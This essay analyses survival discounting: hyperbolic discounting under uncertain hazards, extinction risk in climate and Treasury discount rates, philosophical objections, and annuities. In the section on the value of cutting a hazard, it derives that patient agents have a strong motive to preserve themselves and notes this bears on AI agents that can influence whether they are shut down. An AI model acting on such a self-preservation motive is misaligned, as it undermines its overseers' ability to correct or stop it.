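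Halevy illustrates this with two kinds of promise, those that people keep and those that they break. Suppose people break 10 percent of promises. In the earlier choice between 100 dollars today and 110 in a year, the 110 is then worth 99 dollars on average, so someone with no impatience takes the 100. If she chooses between 100 dollars in ten years and 110 in eleven, both depend on the same promise and are worth 90 and 99, so she plans to wait for the 110. If the 100 dollars is on offer ten years later, she knows that the promise was good and still prefers the 110.

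Some evidence suggests that this kind of doubt affects people's choices. Halevy cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer, in which children chose delayed rewards more often after experimenters had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. But Daniel Read found that people discount a period more heavily when an experimenter divides it into shorter ones, and this effect can look like diminishing impatience even without any hazard.

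### Ageing and other changing hazards

Falling hazards are plausible for promises and new acquaintances, but the risk of death rises with age from about 14 onwards. On its own, this would make people more impatient about distant delays than about near ones. Halevy argues that people also learn how frail they are. In this model, a person's hazard is her frailty multiplied by a factor that grows at annual rate b. She doesn't know her frailty, but the longer she lives, the lower it probably is. If her prior is exponential, as in Sozou's model, her expected hazard falls over time if it starts above b.

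This condition is hard to meet for human mortality. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, which makes b about 9 percent, so a young adult would have to start out expecting a 9 percent chance of dying each year. Halevy's model also allows lower starting estimates, but only if the young adult is extremely unsure of them. Surveys suggest some learning of this kind. According to Halevy, people estimate their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately, but overestimate their chance of then surviving to an older age. This might reflect a belief that anyone who lives that long must be robust, but it doesn't show that people expect their hazard to fall.

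Sozou and Robert Seymour found in 2003 that if an animal faces an unknown constant hazard and its fertility declines with age, its discount rate first falls, while learning about the hazard has the larger effect, and then rises once ageing does.

Omar Azfar added impatience to Sozou's model in *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* (1999). If an agent has a rate of pure time preference of 0.5 percent a year and faces an unknown hazard averaging 1 percent, its overall discount rate starts at 1.5 percent and falls to 1 percent by year 100 and 0.6 percent by year 1,000. The rate approaches the rate of pure time preference as the agent becomes convinced that it is safe. The agent's choices remain time-consistent, as Halevy's theorem requires.

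Halevy also reports that Azfar contrasted uncertainty about the hazard with uncertainty about which discount rate is correct. Averaging over possible discount rates gives the same kind of curve as averaging over possible hazards, but it leads to inconsistent choices. Surviving for a century gives an agent evidence about its hazard but not about how much it ought to value the future, so it has no reason to revise its weights on the possible discount rates, and its discount curve restarts from the new date.

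### Why people change their minds

If uncertainty about the hazard rate can produce a hyperbolic discount curve without any inconsistency, it can't easily explain cases where people really do change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) raise this objection to Sozou in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. They take an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which someone decides in February whether to spend seven hours on her tax return on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. She picks April 1, but as the day approaches she puts it off. Similarly, people start saving for Christmas in January and then spend the money on a summer holiday.

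Dasgupta and Maskin point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different things. Sozou compares two decisions made at the same time, one about near rewards and one about distant rewards, whereas the tax example involves one decision that a person faces at two different times. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that in cases like the tax example, Sozou's model predicts the opposite of what people do. Suppose Congress might repeal the tax, which would make the return unnecessary. The longer Congress goes without repealing it, the less likely repeal seems, so the person has less reason to delay and should be even more determined to do the work on April 1.

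By Halevy's first theorem, though, her determination shouldn't change. Her choice depends on the chance that the task will disappear between April 1 and April 15 if it hasn't disappeared by April 1, and that chance is the same whether she calculates it in February or in late March. Her estimate of the risk over the next two weeks falls as time passes, but this doesn't affect a choice between two fixed dates. Likewise, in the example with 10 and 16 units, the patient agent values the later option at 1.07 times the earlier one in both year 0 and year 100.

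The objection still succeeds in a weaker form, since Sozou's model can't produce the reversals that people show. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves this for a much wider class of models. If a reward available today is certain, and the chance of receiving a reward falls steadily towards zero the later it is due, then anyone who maximises expected utility will never reverse a choice between two dated rewards merely because time has passed. Researchers therefore can't explain reversals just by changing the hazard's shape.

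It is less clear how often people reverse their choices. Halevy observed in 2005 that the experiments on diminishing impatience had all questioned people at a single point in time, so researchers had only inferred the reversals. People who expect to change their minds should be willing to restrict their future options, but one study Halevy cites found only limited demand for this.

### Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive

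Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive as well as whether it will. In their example, a blackbird is waiting for raspberries to ripen. Crows may eat them first, and this constant hazard gives the bird a reason to discount. The raspberries also have a most likely ripening date but might ripen sooner. A blackberry bush further off has more food but will probably ripen later, and the bird can watch only one bush at a time.

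For example, suppose the crows arrive at a rate of 5 percent a day. The raspberries contain 100 calories and should be ripe on day 10, while the blackberries contain 135 and should be ripe on day 20. Each bush has a 3 percent chance of ripening on any given day before then. If neither bush has ripened or lost its fruit, the bird can expect the following from each:

| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries | Better choice |
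|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 71 | Blackberries |
| 5 | 79.8 | 80.3 | Blackberries |
| 6 | 83.2 | 82.4 | Raspberries |
| 9 | 95 | 90 | Raspberries |

At first, the blackberries are attractive largely because they might ripen early, before the crows come. As the days pass and the fruit stays green, the chance of this shrinks. The chance that the raspberries will ripen early shrinks too, but they will be ripe soon anyway. During the sixth day the bird should switch to the raspberries, the smaller, earlier reward, as people do in the Christmas example.

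The bird has no pure time preference, and its choices are consistent. It could have predicted on day 0 that it would switch if nothing had ripened, and it would not have wanted to prevent the switch. Saito's theorem doesn't apply because the rewards have no fixed dates. According to Saito, this was the only model at the time that avoided the theorem's result while still assuming expected utility.

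An animal that evolved with this kind of uncertainty can become genuinely inconsistent in a situation without it. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that natural selection gave animals urges that suit the typical case. In a laboratory where food always arrives on schedule, the same urges make an animal give up a larger meal for no good reason. Dasgupta and Maskin apply this idea to experiments from the 1970s in which pigeons pecked one key for a small amount of food soon or another for a larger amount later. The birds could change their choice partway through, unless they had first pecked a third key that removed the option.

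Many pigeons that chose the larger reward later switched to the smaller one, and few switched the other way. Hardly any used the third key at first. With practice, some came to use it regularly, mostly birds that had often switched. We would expect this from animals that learn to control an urge that doesn't suit their situation. But the experiments didn't measure how uncertain food is for wild pigeons, so they don't show where the urge came from. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that a proper test would need to examine the decisions a species typically faces. Their result also depends on how the chance of early arrival is distributed. If the larger reward had no chance of arriving during the first few days but the smaller one did, those days could pass without making the smaller one more attractive.

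### When only the present is certain

A person can also reverse her choices under a known, constant hazard if she doesn't maximise expected utility. Many people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which economists call the certainty effect. In 2008 Halevy suggested that the effect could explain diminishing impatience, since a reward today is certain and every future reward carries some risk.

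Suppose someone faces a hazard of 1 percent per step and values any uncertain reward at 90 percent of its expected value. She prefers 10 units now to 11.5 units in 5 steps, which are worth only 9.8 to her. If both rewards are 50 steps further away, both are uncertain, so the penalty applies to both and she plans to wait for the 11.5. But when the 10 units become available, they are certain, and she takes them. Her choices are therefore inconsistent over time even though she has no pure time preference.

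*The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2020) cites two experiments that support the connection. When experimenters added an explicit risk to immediate rewards, people's special preference for the present almost disappeared.

The exact relationship took several attempts to establish. Halevy claimed that diminishing impatience was equivalent to the common ratio effect, a broader pattern in which people switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when the chances of winning both fall in proportion. *Strotz Meets Allais* (Saito 2011) showed that this equivalence fails in one direction and proposed that diminishing impatience was equivalent to the certainty effect instead. That was also wrong for Halevy's model, because Saito's proof treated time as continuous and the model uses discrete steps. In their joint paper, Chakraborty and colleagues consider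 rewards in continuous time under a constant hazard. They show that people reverse their choices when the earlier reward becomes immediate if and only if they show the certainty effect, and that people who satisfy the main axiom of expected utility never do. A patient agent that weights benefits strictly by their probability therefore avoids this kind of inconsistency.

### Learning with many discount factors

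Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's idea to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. In their version, each run has a constant hazard, drawn at random, that the agent can't observe. They prove that if the hazards follow an exponential distribution, every policy has the same value as it would under hyperbolic discounting with no hazard.

Standard learning methods can't use a hyperbola directly, because they multiply the value of the next state by a fixed discount factor γ, and a hyperbola has no fixed factor. But an average of exponential curves can be a hyperbola. The average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which gives one half after one step and one third after two. Fedus and colleagues therefore trained a single neural network to estimate the value of each action under many discount factors at once. A weighted sum of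 these estimates approximates the hyperbolic value.

They tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. The first path has 1 step and a reward of 1, the second has 4 steps and a reward of 2, the third has 9 steps and a reward of 3, and so on. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard, then compared its estimates with the true value of each path when hazards averaged 5 percent per step.

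With the correct prior, the mean squared error was 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor had errors between 0.57 and 2.81. A factor of 0.975 was enough to pick the best path, but it gave inaccurate values for the others. For instance, it would give a reward of 10 after 100 steps a value of 0.8, when the true value is 1.7.

The advantage shrank or disappeared when the prior was wrong. An agent that assumed half the true average hazard had an error of 0.81, worse than the best agent with a single discount factor. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.24, compared with 0.27 for an exponential agent with a well-chosen discount factor of 0.975.

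Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong learning agent for Atari video games, and it improved performance in 14 of 19 games. But a second version that learned with many discount factors and chose its actions using only one did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from the extra learning task rather than from hyperbolic discounting. This isn't surprising, since these games don't expose the agent to the kind of unknown hazard that would make hyperbolic discounting appropriate.

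The method also leaves out what Sozou's agent learns by surviving. Schultheis and colleagues object that the method's policy doesn't change with time. It applies the same hyperbola afresh at every decision, like the agent with a hyperbolic taste in the earlier example. This made no difference in Pathworld, where the agent decides only once, but it can make an agent abandon its own plans over a series of decisions.

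Schultheis and colleagues instead let the value of each state depend on how long the agent has survived. They tested the method on two simulated problems with a hyperbolic survival function. In one, the agent receives a steady income, which it can spend for an immediate reward or invest for future interest. At first it spends, because the hazard might be high. Once it has survived long enough to expect a low hazard, it starts to invest. In the other, it first collects a small reward nearby and later sets off for a larger one further away. With exponential discounting, the agent's policy doesn't change over time in either problem.

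Schultheis and colleagues call these changes preference reversals, but they go the opposite way from those in the tax and Christmas examples, because the agent becomes more willing to wait. They are also part of the best plan from the start. An observer who didn't know the agent's beliefs might think it had become less impatient, although only its confidence of surviving had increased.

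## Extinction risk as the only reason to discount future generations

The agents discussed so far have weighed benefits to themselves. A government that plans for the next two centuries weighs benefits to different people, most of them not yet born, and if it is impatient, it favors people alive today over those born later. But humanity, like a single agent, might not survive, and that could give even a patient government a reason to discount future benefits.

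Henry Sidgwick took this position in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907). He argued that the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian must care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. He allowed an exception for uncertainty, because we can't be sure how our actions will affect later people, or even that there will be any.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. Roy Harrod, in *Towards a Dynamic Economics* (1948), more bluntly called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". Ramsey did not consider extinction, because the community in his model lasts forever. As Mintz-Woo points out, Ramsey was writing about decisions under certainty, so one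 can agree with him about impatience and still discount for risk.

### The Stern Review

The Stern Review (2006), economist Nicholas Stern's study of climate change for the British government, quantified Sidgwick's exception. It set δ, the first term of the Ramsey rule r = δ + ηg, at 0.1 percent a year to account for the risk that humanity would die out for reasons unrelated to climate policy, with nothing added for impatience. At that hazard rate, humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a century (0.999^100).

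Extinction risk thus takes the place of impatience in the usual formula. Stern set η at 1 and expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3 percent a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, whose climate model was the best known at the time, set δ at 1.5 percent. The table shows the effect of changing only δ while the growth term stays the same.

| δ | Discount rate | Value today of £1 million of damage in 100 years | Value today of £1 million of damage in 200 years |
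|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | £249,000 | £62,000 |
| 1.5% | 2.8% | £63,000 | £4,000 |

Extinction risk alone can't justify the higher figure, since a hazard of 1.5 percent a year would mean a 78 percent chance of human extinction within a century. Anyone who uses that figure must have another reason, such as impatience or a wish to match market interest rates.

Nordhaus thought Stern's figure had absurd results. In a 2007 review he imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently reduce consumption by 0.1 percent starting in 2200. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up as much as 56 percent of a year's consumption to prevent it. With δ at 1.5 percent, the same calculation gives about 0.4 percent. The results differ so much because all the years after 2200 together count for as much as about 820 years of the present when δ is 0.1 percent, but less than four when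 it is 1.5 percent.

A patient planner could accept this result, because small losses to every later generation add up to a very large one. But most of that loss falls on people many centuries away, so the 56 percent is only as reliable as the assumption that the hazard will stay at 0.1 percent that long.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Stern later looked for a deeper justification with Graciela Chichilnisky and Peter Hammond. They start from a thought experiment by William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which someone chooses a policy without knowing which person they will turn out to be. If 1,000 people will ever live, an impartial chooser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being each of them. The policy with the best prospects for the chooser is then the one with the highest total well-being, regardless of when each person lives.

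The method fails if the generations never end, because equal positive chances of being each of infinitely many people would add up to more than 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid this problem by including extinction. They require the chances to be equal given that a person's generation comes to exist, so the overall chance of being a particular person is proportional to the survival function.

For example, suppose each generation has 100 people and there is a 10 percent risk of extinction between one generation and the next. On average 1,000 people will ever live. The chooser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being any given member of the first generation, and 0.81 in 1,000 of being any given member of the third. If U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on are the total well-being of each generation if it exists, the chooser can expect:

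[U₀ + 0.9U₁ + 0.81U₂ + ...] / 1,000

When policies don't affect the number of people, the divisor is the same for every policy, so the chooser should pick the one with the largest survival-weighted sum. This is survival discounting applied to generations, and Chichilnisky and colleagues call it extinction discounting. They show that maximising this expected total is also coherent and time-consistent when a policy can change the size of each generation.

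The result requires a hazard that human action doesn't affect, well-being that has an upper and a lower limit, and a finite expected number of people. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a population that grew by 0.2 percent a year forever would violate the last requirement, because its expected total would be infinite. So would a constant population whose survival function was Sozou's hyperbola. It is a little odd for fairness between generations to depend on humanity being likely to die out soon enough to keep this total finite. The argument also won't persuade anyone who thinks that a gamble over which person to be is the wrong way to decide what people owe each other.

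### The catastrophe term in British policy

The British Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate included 1 percentage point for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom, in their 2026 review for the Treasury, note that this was meant to cover existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project would become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If all of it had been extinction risk, it would have implied a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century, more than six times Stern's figure.

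They recommended keeping the 1 percent but redefining it as a premium to reflect that most public projects do the most good when society is already doing well and people need it least. The 1 percent would no longer include individual mortality, and officials would account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits.

Disasters short of extinction, such as a war or a deep depression, would lower the discount rate because they leave survivors poorer than people today, and an extra pound is worth more to them. Freeman and Groom therefore subtract half a percentage point from the rate for rare disasters.

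| Component | Old rate | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growing wealth (ηg) | 1 × 2% = 2.0% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Disasters that people survive | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards bond yields, surveys and foreign practice | none | 0.125% |
| "Catastrophic risk", later a premium for project risk | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3.0% |

For projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommended a rate of only 1.5 percent. For effects more than 125 years away, they advised against using a standard rate, because a small error in the rate compounds into a very large one. They recommended that officials instead analyse directly how the project would affect people's welfare.

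The government cut the headline rate to 3 percent in the October 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. At 3 percent, a benefit 30 years away counts for 41 percent of its value, up from 36 percent.

Freeman and Groom's formula includes impatience but has no separate allowance for extinction, which is nearly the reverse of Stern's. The two have different uses. An official appraising a bypass needs a rate that suits the next few decades, when an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year makes little difference, while Stern was weighing harms that could last for centuries.

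### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit accepted that remote effects are often less certain. But in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he objected to expressing this through what he called a probabilistic discount rate, because it misrepresents the planner as thinking that later harms matter less, when the planner only believes they are less likely. John Broome similarly argues that planners should list the possible scenarios and give each a probability.

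A discount rate can also imply the wrong probabilities. If engineers bury nuclear waste in containers that slowly corrode, a leak becomes more likely as time passes. A planner who discounted all distant effects as uncertain, without checking how likely this one was, would treat a leak as less likely the further in the future it was.

Mintz-Woo agrees that a full list of scenarios would be ideal, but defends the discount rate as a shortcut that gives the same ranking of policies. The planner also doesn't have to decide how bad extinction would be, because that value cancels out when policies are compared, as it does for a single agent with a fixed hazard. In the nuclear example, the planner would estimate the chance of a leak separately and use the discount rate only for the chance that nobody will be around to suffer from it.

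This is a good defence of a rate that represents one clearly stated risk. But the Treasury's experience suggests that Parfit was right to worry. Its 1 percent rate combined several risks in unknown proportions, so nobody could check it against an estimate of any of them.

Simon Caney goes further than Parfit and denies that risk is a reason to discount at all. On his view, an 85 percent chance of serious harm calls for the same response as certainty. Mintz-Woo notes that Caney sometimes limits this claim to violations of human rights. Even with that limit, the claim is hard to accept when resources are scarce. If a government can prevent only one of two equally serious violations, one certain and the other 85 percent likely, it seems it should prevent the certain one.

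Broome also objects that discounting makes the value of a life depend on the date of the judgment. People who lived before Caesar's wars would have discounted the deaths in the two World Wars so heavily that they judged Caesar's wars to be worse, which seems absurd to us. Mintz-Woo replies that we know the World Wars happened, while people before Caesar could at most have thought them possible. If those people had known that the World Wars would happen, they would also have known that humanity would last until then, and they would have had no reason to discount the deaths.

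With a hazard rate as low as Stern's, the reversal might not occur anyway. Suppose Caesar's wars killed one million people and the World Wars killed 80 million. Discounted over 2,000 years at 0.1 percent a year, the 80 million deaths count as about 11 million, which is still much worse than Caesar's wars. At 0.5 percent, they count as fewer than 4,000.

### Whether the rate fits how people save

Partha Dasgupta and Nordhaus objected that Stern's assumptions don't fit how people behave. Dasgupta considered a simple economy like the one in the earlier saving example, but with a return of 4 percent a year. A planner should then save a share of income equal to (0.04 − δ) / (0.04 × η). With Stern's values of 0.1 percent for δ and 1 for η, that share is 97.5 percent, far more than any country saves.

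Raising δ to 1.5 percent doesn't solve the problem, because the planner should still save 62.5 percent. Raising η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, makes more difference. With η at 3 and δ still at 0.1 percent, the planner should save 32.5 percent. Dasgupta therefore mainly criticized Stern's choice of η. A planner would also save less in a more realistic economy where new technology makes later generations richer anyway.

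Nordhaus compared Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent with the return on capital, which he put at 5 to 6 percent. When he used Stern's values of δ and η in his own model, the best carbon tax rose about tenfold. When he kept δ near zero but raised η to about 3, so that the model again matched market returns, the tax fell back to roughly its original level. So the evidence from saving and interest rates counts against Stern's combination of δ and η, but doesn't show that people today are impatient about future generations.

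It is also unclear why such evidence should settle a moral question. Markets reflect how living people provide for themselves and their heirs, and people who aren't born yet have no say in them. Mintz-Woo suggests that individuals' revealed time preferences may give society no moral reason to favour one date over another.

Nordhaus has an answer to this that doesn't depend on deferring to people's preferences. If capital earns 6 percent, a pound invested today will be worth about £340 in a century, so a climate project that returned only £10 per pound by then would leave later generations worse off than ordinary investment would. The argument is strong if someone will invest the money and keep it for those generations. If people today would spend it instead, later generations lose the project and get nothing in its place.

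### How well founded the number is

Someone who discounts only for extinction risk still needs to know how large that risk is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. This is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18 percent. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of lasting until 2100. The table converts both estimates to yearly rates, treating Rees's as covering a full century.

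| Basis | Chance of catastrophe within a century | Hazard per year | Weight of a life 200 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 9.5% | 0.10% | 0.82 |
| Ord | 17% | 0.18% | 0.69 |
| Rees | 50% | 0.69% | 0.25 |
| The Treasury's old 1%, if it were all extinction risk | 63% | 1.00% | 0.13 |

Only Stern's figure is strictly about extinction. Ord includes disasters that people survive but that permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation. All these figures are informed guesses, and the choice among them makes a large difference to how much weight effects on the 23rd century receive.

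The hazard can't always have been 0.1 percent a year, because at that rate the chance that humanity would have survived its first 200,000 years is about 1 in 10^87. The Stern Review remarked that the rate seemed high for this reason. Mintz-Woo replies, citing Rees, that the past is a poor guide because people have only recently gained the technology to destroy themselves. But if technology has raised the hazard so quickly, it could change it again, and then a constant rate would be wrong.

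Dasgupta doubts that anyone can estimate such risks more than 100 or 200 years ahead. Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests using the same rate beyond that point, arguing that knowledge fades gradually and any cut-off year would be arbitrary. He also notes that many climate models stop at 2100. The uncertainty is therefore less of a problem for those models, but it remains a problem for a calculation like Nordhaus's wrinkle, where all the damage comes after 2200.

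Another difficulty is that extinction discounting assumes a fixed hazard, when people can affect it. Ord attributes almost all of the risk in his one-in-six estimate to human activities, including engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, and very little to asteroids and volcanoes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) treats the risk from AI as something society can pay to reduce, and finds that a planner might prefer not to develop the most powerful systems if the risk can't be eliminated. Most of the risk that is supposed to justify the discount rate is therefore controllable.

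This hardly matters for a flood barrier, because building it has almost no effect on whether humanity survives. But for a policy on nuclear weapons or AI, the planner would have to work out a separate survival function for each option. The value of extinction would also no longer cancel out, so the planner would lose the main advantage that Mintz-Woo claims for the discount rate.

### Other events that make a policy pointless

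Sidgwick was unsure whether later people would exist and how our actions would affect them. Stern's discount rate accounts only for the first uncertainty. Mintz-Woo extends it to part of the second, arguing that planners may discount for any event after which their choice of policy no longer makes a difference. Extinction is one such event, but there could be others that humanity survives.

An event justifies discounting future generations only if it meets two conditions. Its probability must not depend on anything in the planner's model, including the policy, and what follows the event must be equally good or bad whichever policy the planner chose. A plague unrelated to the climate would meet the first condition but could fail the second. If one climate policy led to a larger population than another, the plague could infect more people, so the choice of policy would still matter after the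 plague struck.

Mintz-Woo estimates a rate for climate policy from three kinds of event:

- Humanity becomes extinct for reasons unrelated to the climate. He adopts Stern's 0.1 percent a year, which he treats as a chance of about 10 percent by 2100.
- People leave Earth and settle elsewhere. He puts this at about 1 percent by 2100, or 0.01 percent a year.
- People stay on Earth but the climate no longer affects them, perhaps because they live under domes. He gives this the same probability.

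The total is 0.12 percent a year. Mintz-Woo presents these values as tentative and says that rapid technological change could make the second or third kind of event more important than extinction. He gave almost no weight to advanced AI freeing people from physical limits, partly because forecasters have tended to predict that such AI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. Forecasters have since predicted shorter waits. Growiec and Prettner list several forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work, and the earliest is 2027.

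The extension is sound as a matter of probability, but it means that each policy needs its own rate. If people moved to Mars, a sea wall on Earth would no longer matter to them, but a vaccine could be just as useful. Freeman and Groom want all departments to use the same rate for projects of the same length and risk. They recommend that officials count obsolescence in the benefits of each project, which makes it easier to use a common rate.

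Mintz-Woo also hopes that a small positive rate will limit how much people today must sacrifice for the future. It does, but the limit is very high. At 0.12 percent a year, an endless future with a constant population and standard of living still counts for as much as about 830 undiscounted years. Someone who finds impartiality towards future people too demanding will probably find this rate too demanding as well.

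### Equal weight, unequal chance of existing

A planner who uses Stern's hazard gives people living 200 years from now a weight of 0.82, because the planner thinks there is an 82 percent chance that they will exist, in which case each counts as much as anyone alive today, and an 18 percent chance that there will be nobody for the policy to help. Mintz-Woo compares this to a coin toss that pays £10 or nothing, which is worth £5 in advance even though nobody will receive £5.

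Extinction discounting is compatible with zero pure time preference because the weight on future people varies only with their chance of existing. If the planner learned that humanity would certainly last another 200 years, extinction discounting would give people living then a weight of 1. The 0.5 percent that the Treasury allows for impatience would still reduce their weight to 0.37.

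## How survival discounting and impatience lead to different behaviour

Agent A will never end, but it is impatient and discounts at 1 percent per step. Agent B has no pure time preference but has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step. Under the conditions set out earlier, both use a discount factor of 0.99 per step and take 10 units now over 20 units in 100 steps, so an observer who saw only choices of this kind could not tell which agent was impatient.

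An agent that discounts only because it might not survive may be able to insure against that risk or reduce it, and it has no reason to discount a benefit that will arrive whether or not the agent is still there. An impatient agent's discounting doesn't depend on the risk, so none of this changes how much it discounts.

### Fair annuities cancel the hazard

Suppose each agent has savings of 1,000 units and no other income, and must decide how much to spend at each step. Let u(c) be the benefit of consuming c units in one step, and u′(c) the benefit of one extra unit, which shrinks as consumption grows. Under the best plan, the agent can't gain by moving a little spending from one step to the next. If savings earn interest at rate r, and the agent consumes c₁ in this step and c₂ in the next, this gives:

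A: u′(c₁) = (1 + r) × 0.99 × u′(c₂)

B: u′(c₁) = (1 + r) × (1 − h) × u′(c₂), with h = 0.01

The left side is what the agent gives up by saving one more unit, and the right side is what it expects to gain. A multiplies the gain by 0.99 because it is impatient, and B does so because it has a 99 percent chance of being alive to spend the money. Suppose interest is zero and an extra unit does half as much good when consumption is twice as high. Both agents then spend 10 units at first and cut spending by 1 percent at each later step, so by step 100 they spend 3.7.

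This is the best B can do alone, but on average B will die with about half of its savings unspent. An annuity, a contract that pays its owner only while the owner is alive, solves this problem. According to Milevsky's *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Yaari was a doctoral student at Stanford when he became the first economist to include annuities in the standard model of lifetime saving. He published the result as *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965).

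Suppose 100 agents like B each put 99 units into a common fund for one step. On average one of them dies, and the other 99 share the 9,900 units, so each gets back 100. An annuity on these terms is *fair*, meaning that the seller neither gains nor loses on average. Survivors earn (1 + r)/(1 − h) on each unit they save, which is more than ordinary savings pay, because they also receive the savings of those who died. B's condition becomes:

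u′(c₁) = [(1 + r)/(1 − h)] × (1 − h) × u′(c₂) = (1 + r) × u′(c₂)

A fair annuity offsets B's risk of death, so B now saves exactly as a patient immortal would. With no interest, it spends the same amount at every step, and its 1,000 units buy 10 units per step for as long as it lives. A is certain to survive, so a fair annuity pays it no more than ordinary savings do, and it still cuts its spending to 3.7 units by step 100.

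In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, Robert Barro and James Friedman (1977) set out the result in discrete time. They argue that, with perfect insurance, survival probabilities have no net effect on when a person prefers to consume, because they affect both what she wants and what she can afford. This contradicts Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, Arthur Pigou and Milton Friedman, who had argued that people discount the future because they may not live to see it. The result also holds if she borrows. If the interest rate is zero and her risk of death is 1 percent, a fair lender who gives her 100 dollars now will require 101.01 dollars back if she survives, which removes the temptation to spend early and die in debt.

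Real insurers charge for their costs, so a real annuity cancels only part of the hazard. If survivors earn 0.6 percent more than on ordinary savings, rather than 1 percent more, B will still discount by about 0.4 percent per step. An agent that is averse to the risk of a short life would keep some of its discounting even at fair prices. In Bommier's model, such an agent discounts by more than its hazard, and a fair annuity compensates it only for the hazard.

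Annuities also can't protect against a danger that kills everyone at once. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) considers people who face an individual death risk m and an extinction risk M in each period. A purely selfish person with no impatience discounts at about m + M and doesn't care which risk might kill her. But an annuity fund pays survivors with the savings of the dead, and extinction would leave no survivors to pay. If m is 1 percent and M is 0.1 percent, fair annuities can lower her discount rate from 1.1 percent only to 0.1 percent.

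### What a lasting cut in the hazard is worth

Now suppose that each agent receives u units of benefit at every step for as long as it lasts. In continuous time, an agent with pure time preference δ and hazard h values this stream at

∫₀^∞ u × e^(−(δ+h)t) dt = u/(δ + h)

With one unit per step, the stream is worth 100 to both agents, because A's δ and B's h are both 1 percent. Permanently halving B's hazard raises the stream's value to B to 200. Its value to A stays at 100 because A has no hazard to reduce.

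B should therefore pay for safety when A should not. Suppose a device costs 0.3 units per step and permanently halves the hazard. B would keep only 0.7 units per step but could expect to last 200 steps instead of 100, so the value of its future income would rise from 100 units to 140. B should accept any price up to half its income. A would gain nothing from the device, and paying for it would reduce the value of A's future income to 70 units.

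The gain is so large because the device reduces B's risk permanently. If it removed all of B's risk for a single step, it would be worth only 1 unit, since it would save B from a 1 percent chance of losing a future worth 100.

Survival discounting thus gives an agent a motive to preserve itself. The motive is stronger in more patient agents, as the table shows for agents that all start with a hazard of 1 percent per step.

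| Pure time preference per step | Value with a hazard of 1% | Value with a hazard of 0.5% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 67 | 100 | 33 |
| 1% | 50 | 67 | 17 |
| 2% | 33 | 40 | 7 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 18.2 | 1.5 |

An impatient agent gains little from raising its chance of survival, because most of the extra steps lie in a future it already discounts heavily. A patient agent gives those steps full weight if it reaches them. This difference will matter for AI agents that can affect whether someone shuts them down.

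A still values its own survival. If A ended now, it would lose a future that it values at 100 units, as much as B would lose. If both agents faced an additional hazard of 1 percent per step, the value of the stream would fall to 50 for each of them, so they would give up the same amount to avoid it. An observer therefore can't tell them apart by how they respond to a new danger, only by how they respond to an offer to remove the danger that B already faces.

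The formula also implies that reducing the hazard by a given amount is worth less to an agent in greater danger. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.9 percent raises a patient agent's prospects by 11 units, but lowering it from 2 to 1.9 percent raises them by only 2.6. *The Paradox of Doom* argues that people who acknowledge the risk of extinction have less incentive to prevent it, because they discount the future more. A selfish person who learned that extinction was more likely than she had thought could reasonably do less to prevent it, if the available measures would reduce the risk by only a small, fixed amount.

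Annuities make a longer life more valuable. In the earlier example, B had 3.7 units to spend at step 100 without annuities and 10 with them, so annuities gave it more reason to want to be alive then. Social Security, the American public pension, works like an annuity because it pays retired people for as long as they live. *Mortality Risk Insurance and the Value of Life* estimates that Social Security adds 10.6 trillion dollars, or 11 percent, to the value of the gains in longevity since 1940.

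But the doubling from 100 to 200 assumes that each extra step adds one unit of benefit. If B must live on its 1,000 units of savings, halving the hazard also halves its fair annuity, from 10 units per step to 5. If consuming c units gives a benefit of √c, B's expected total benefit then rises by 41 percent instead of 100 percent.

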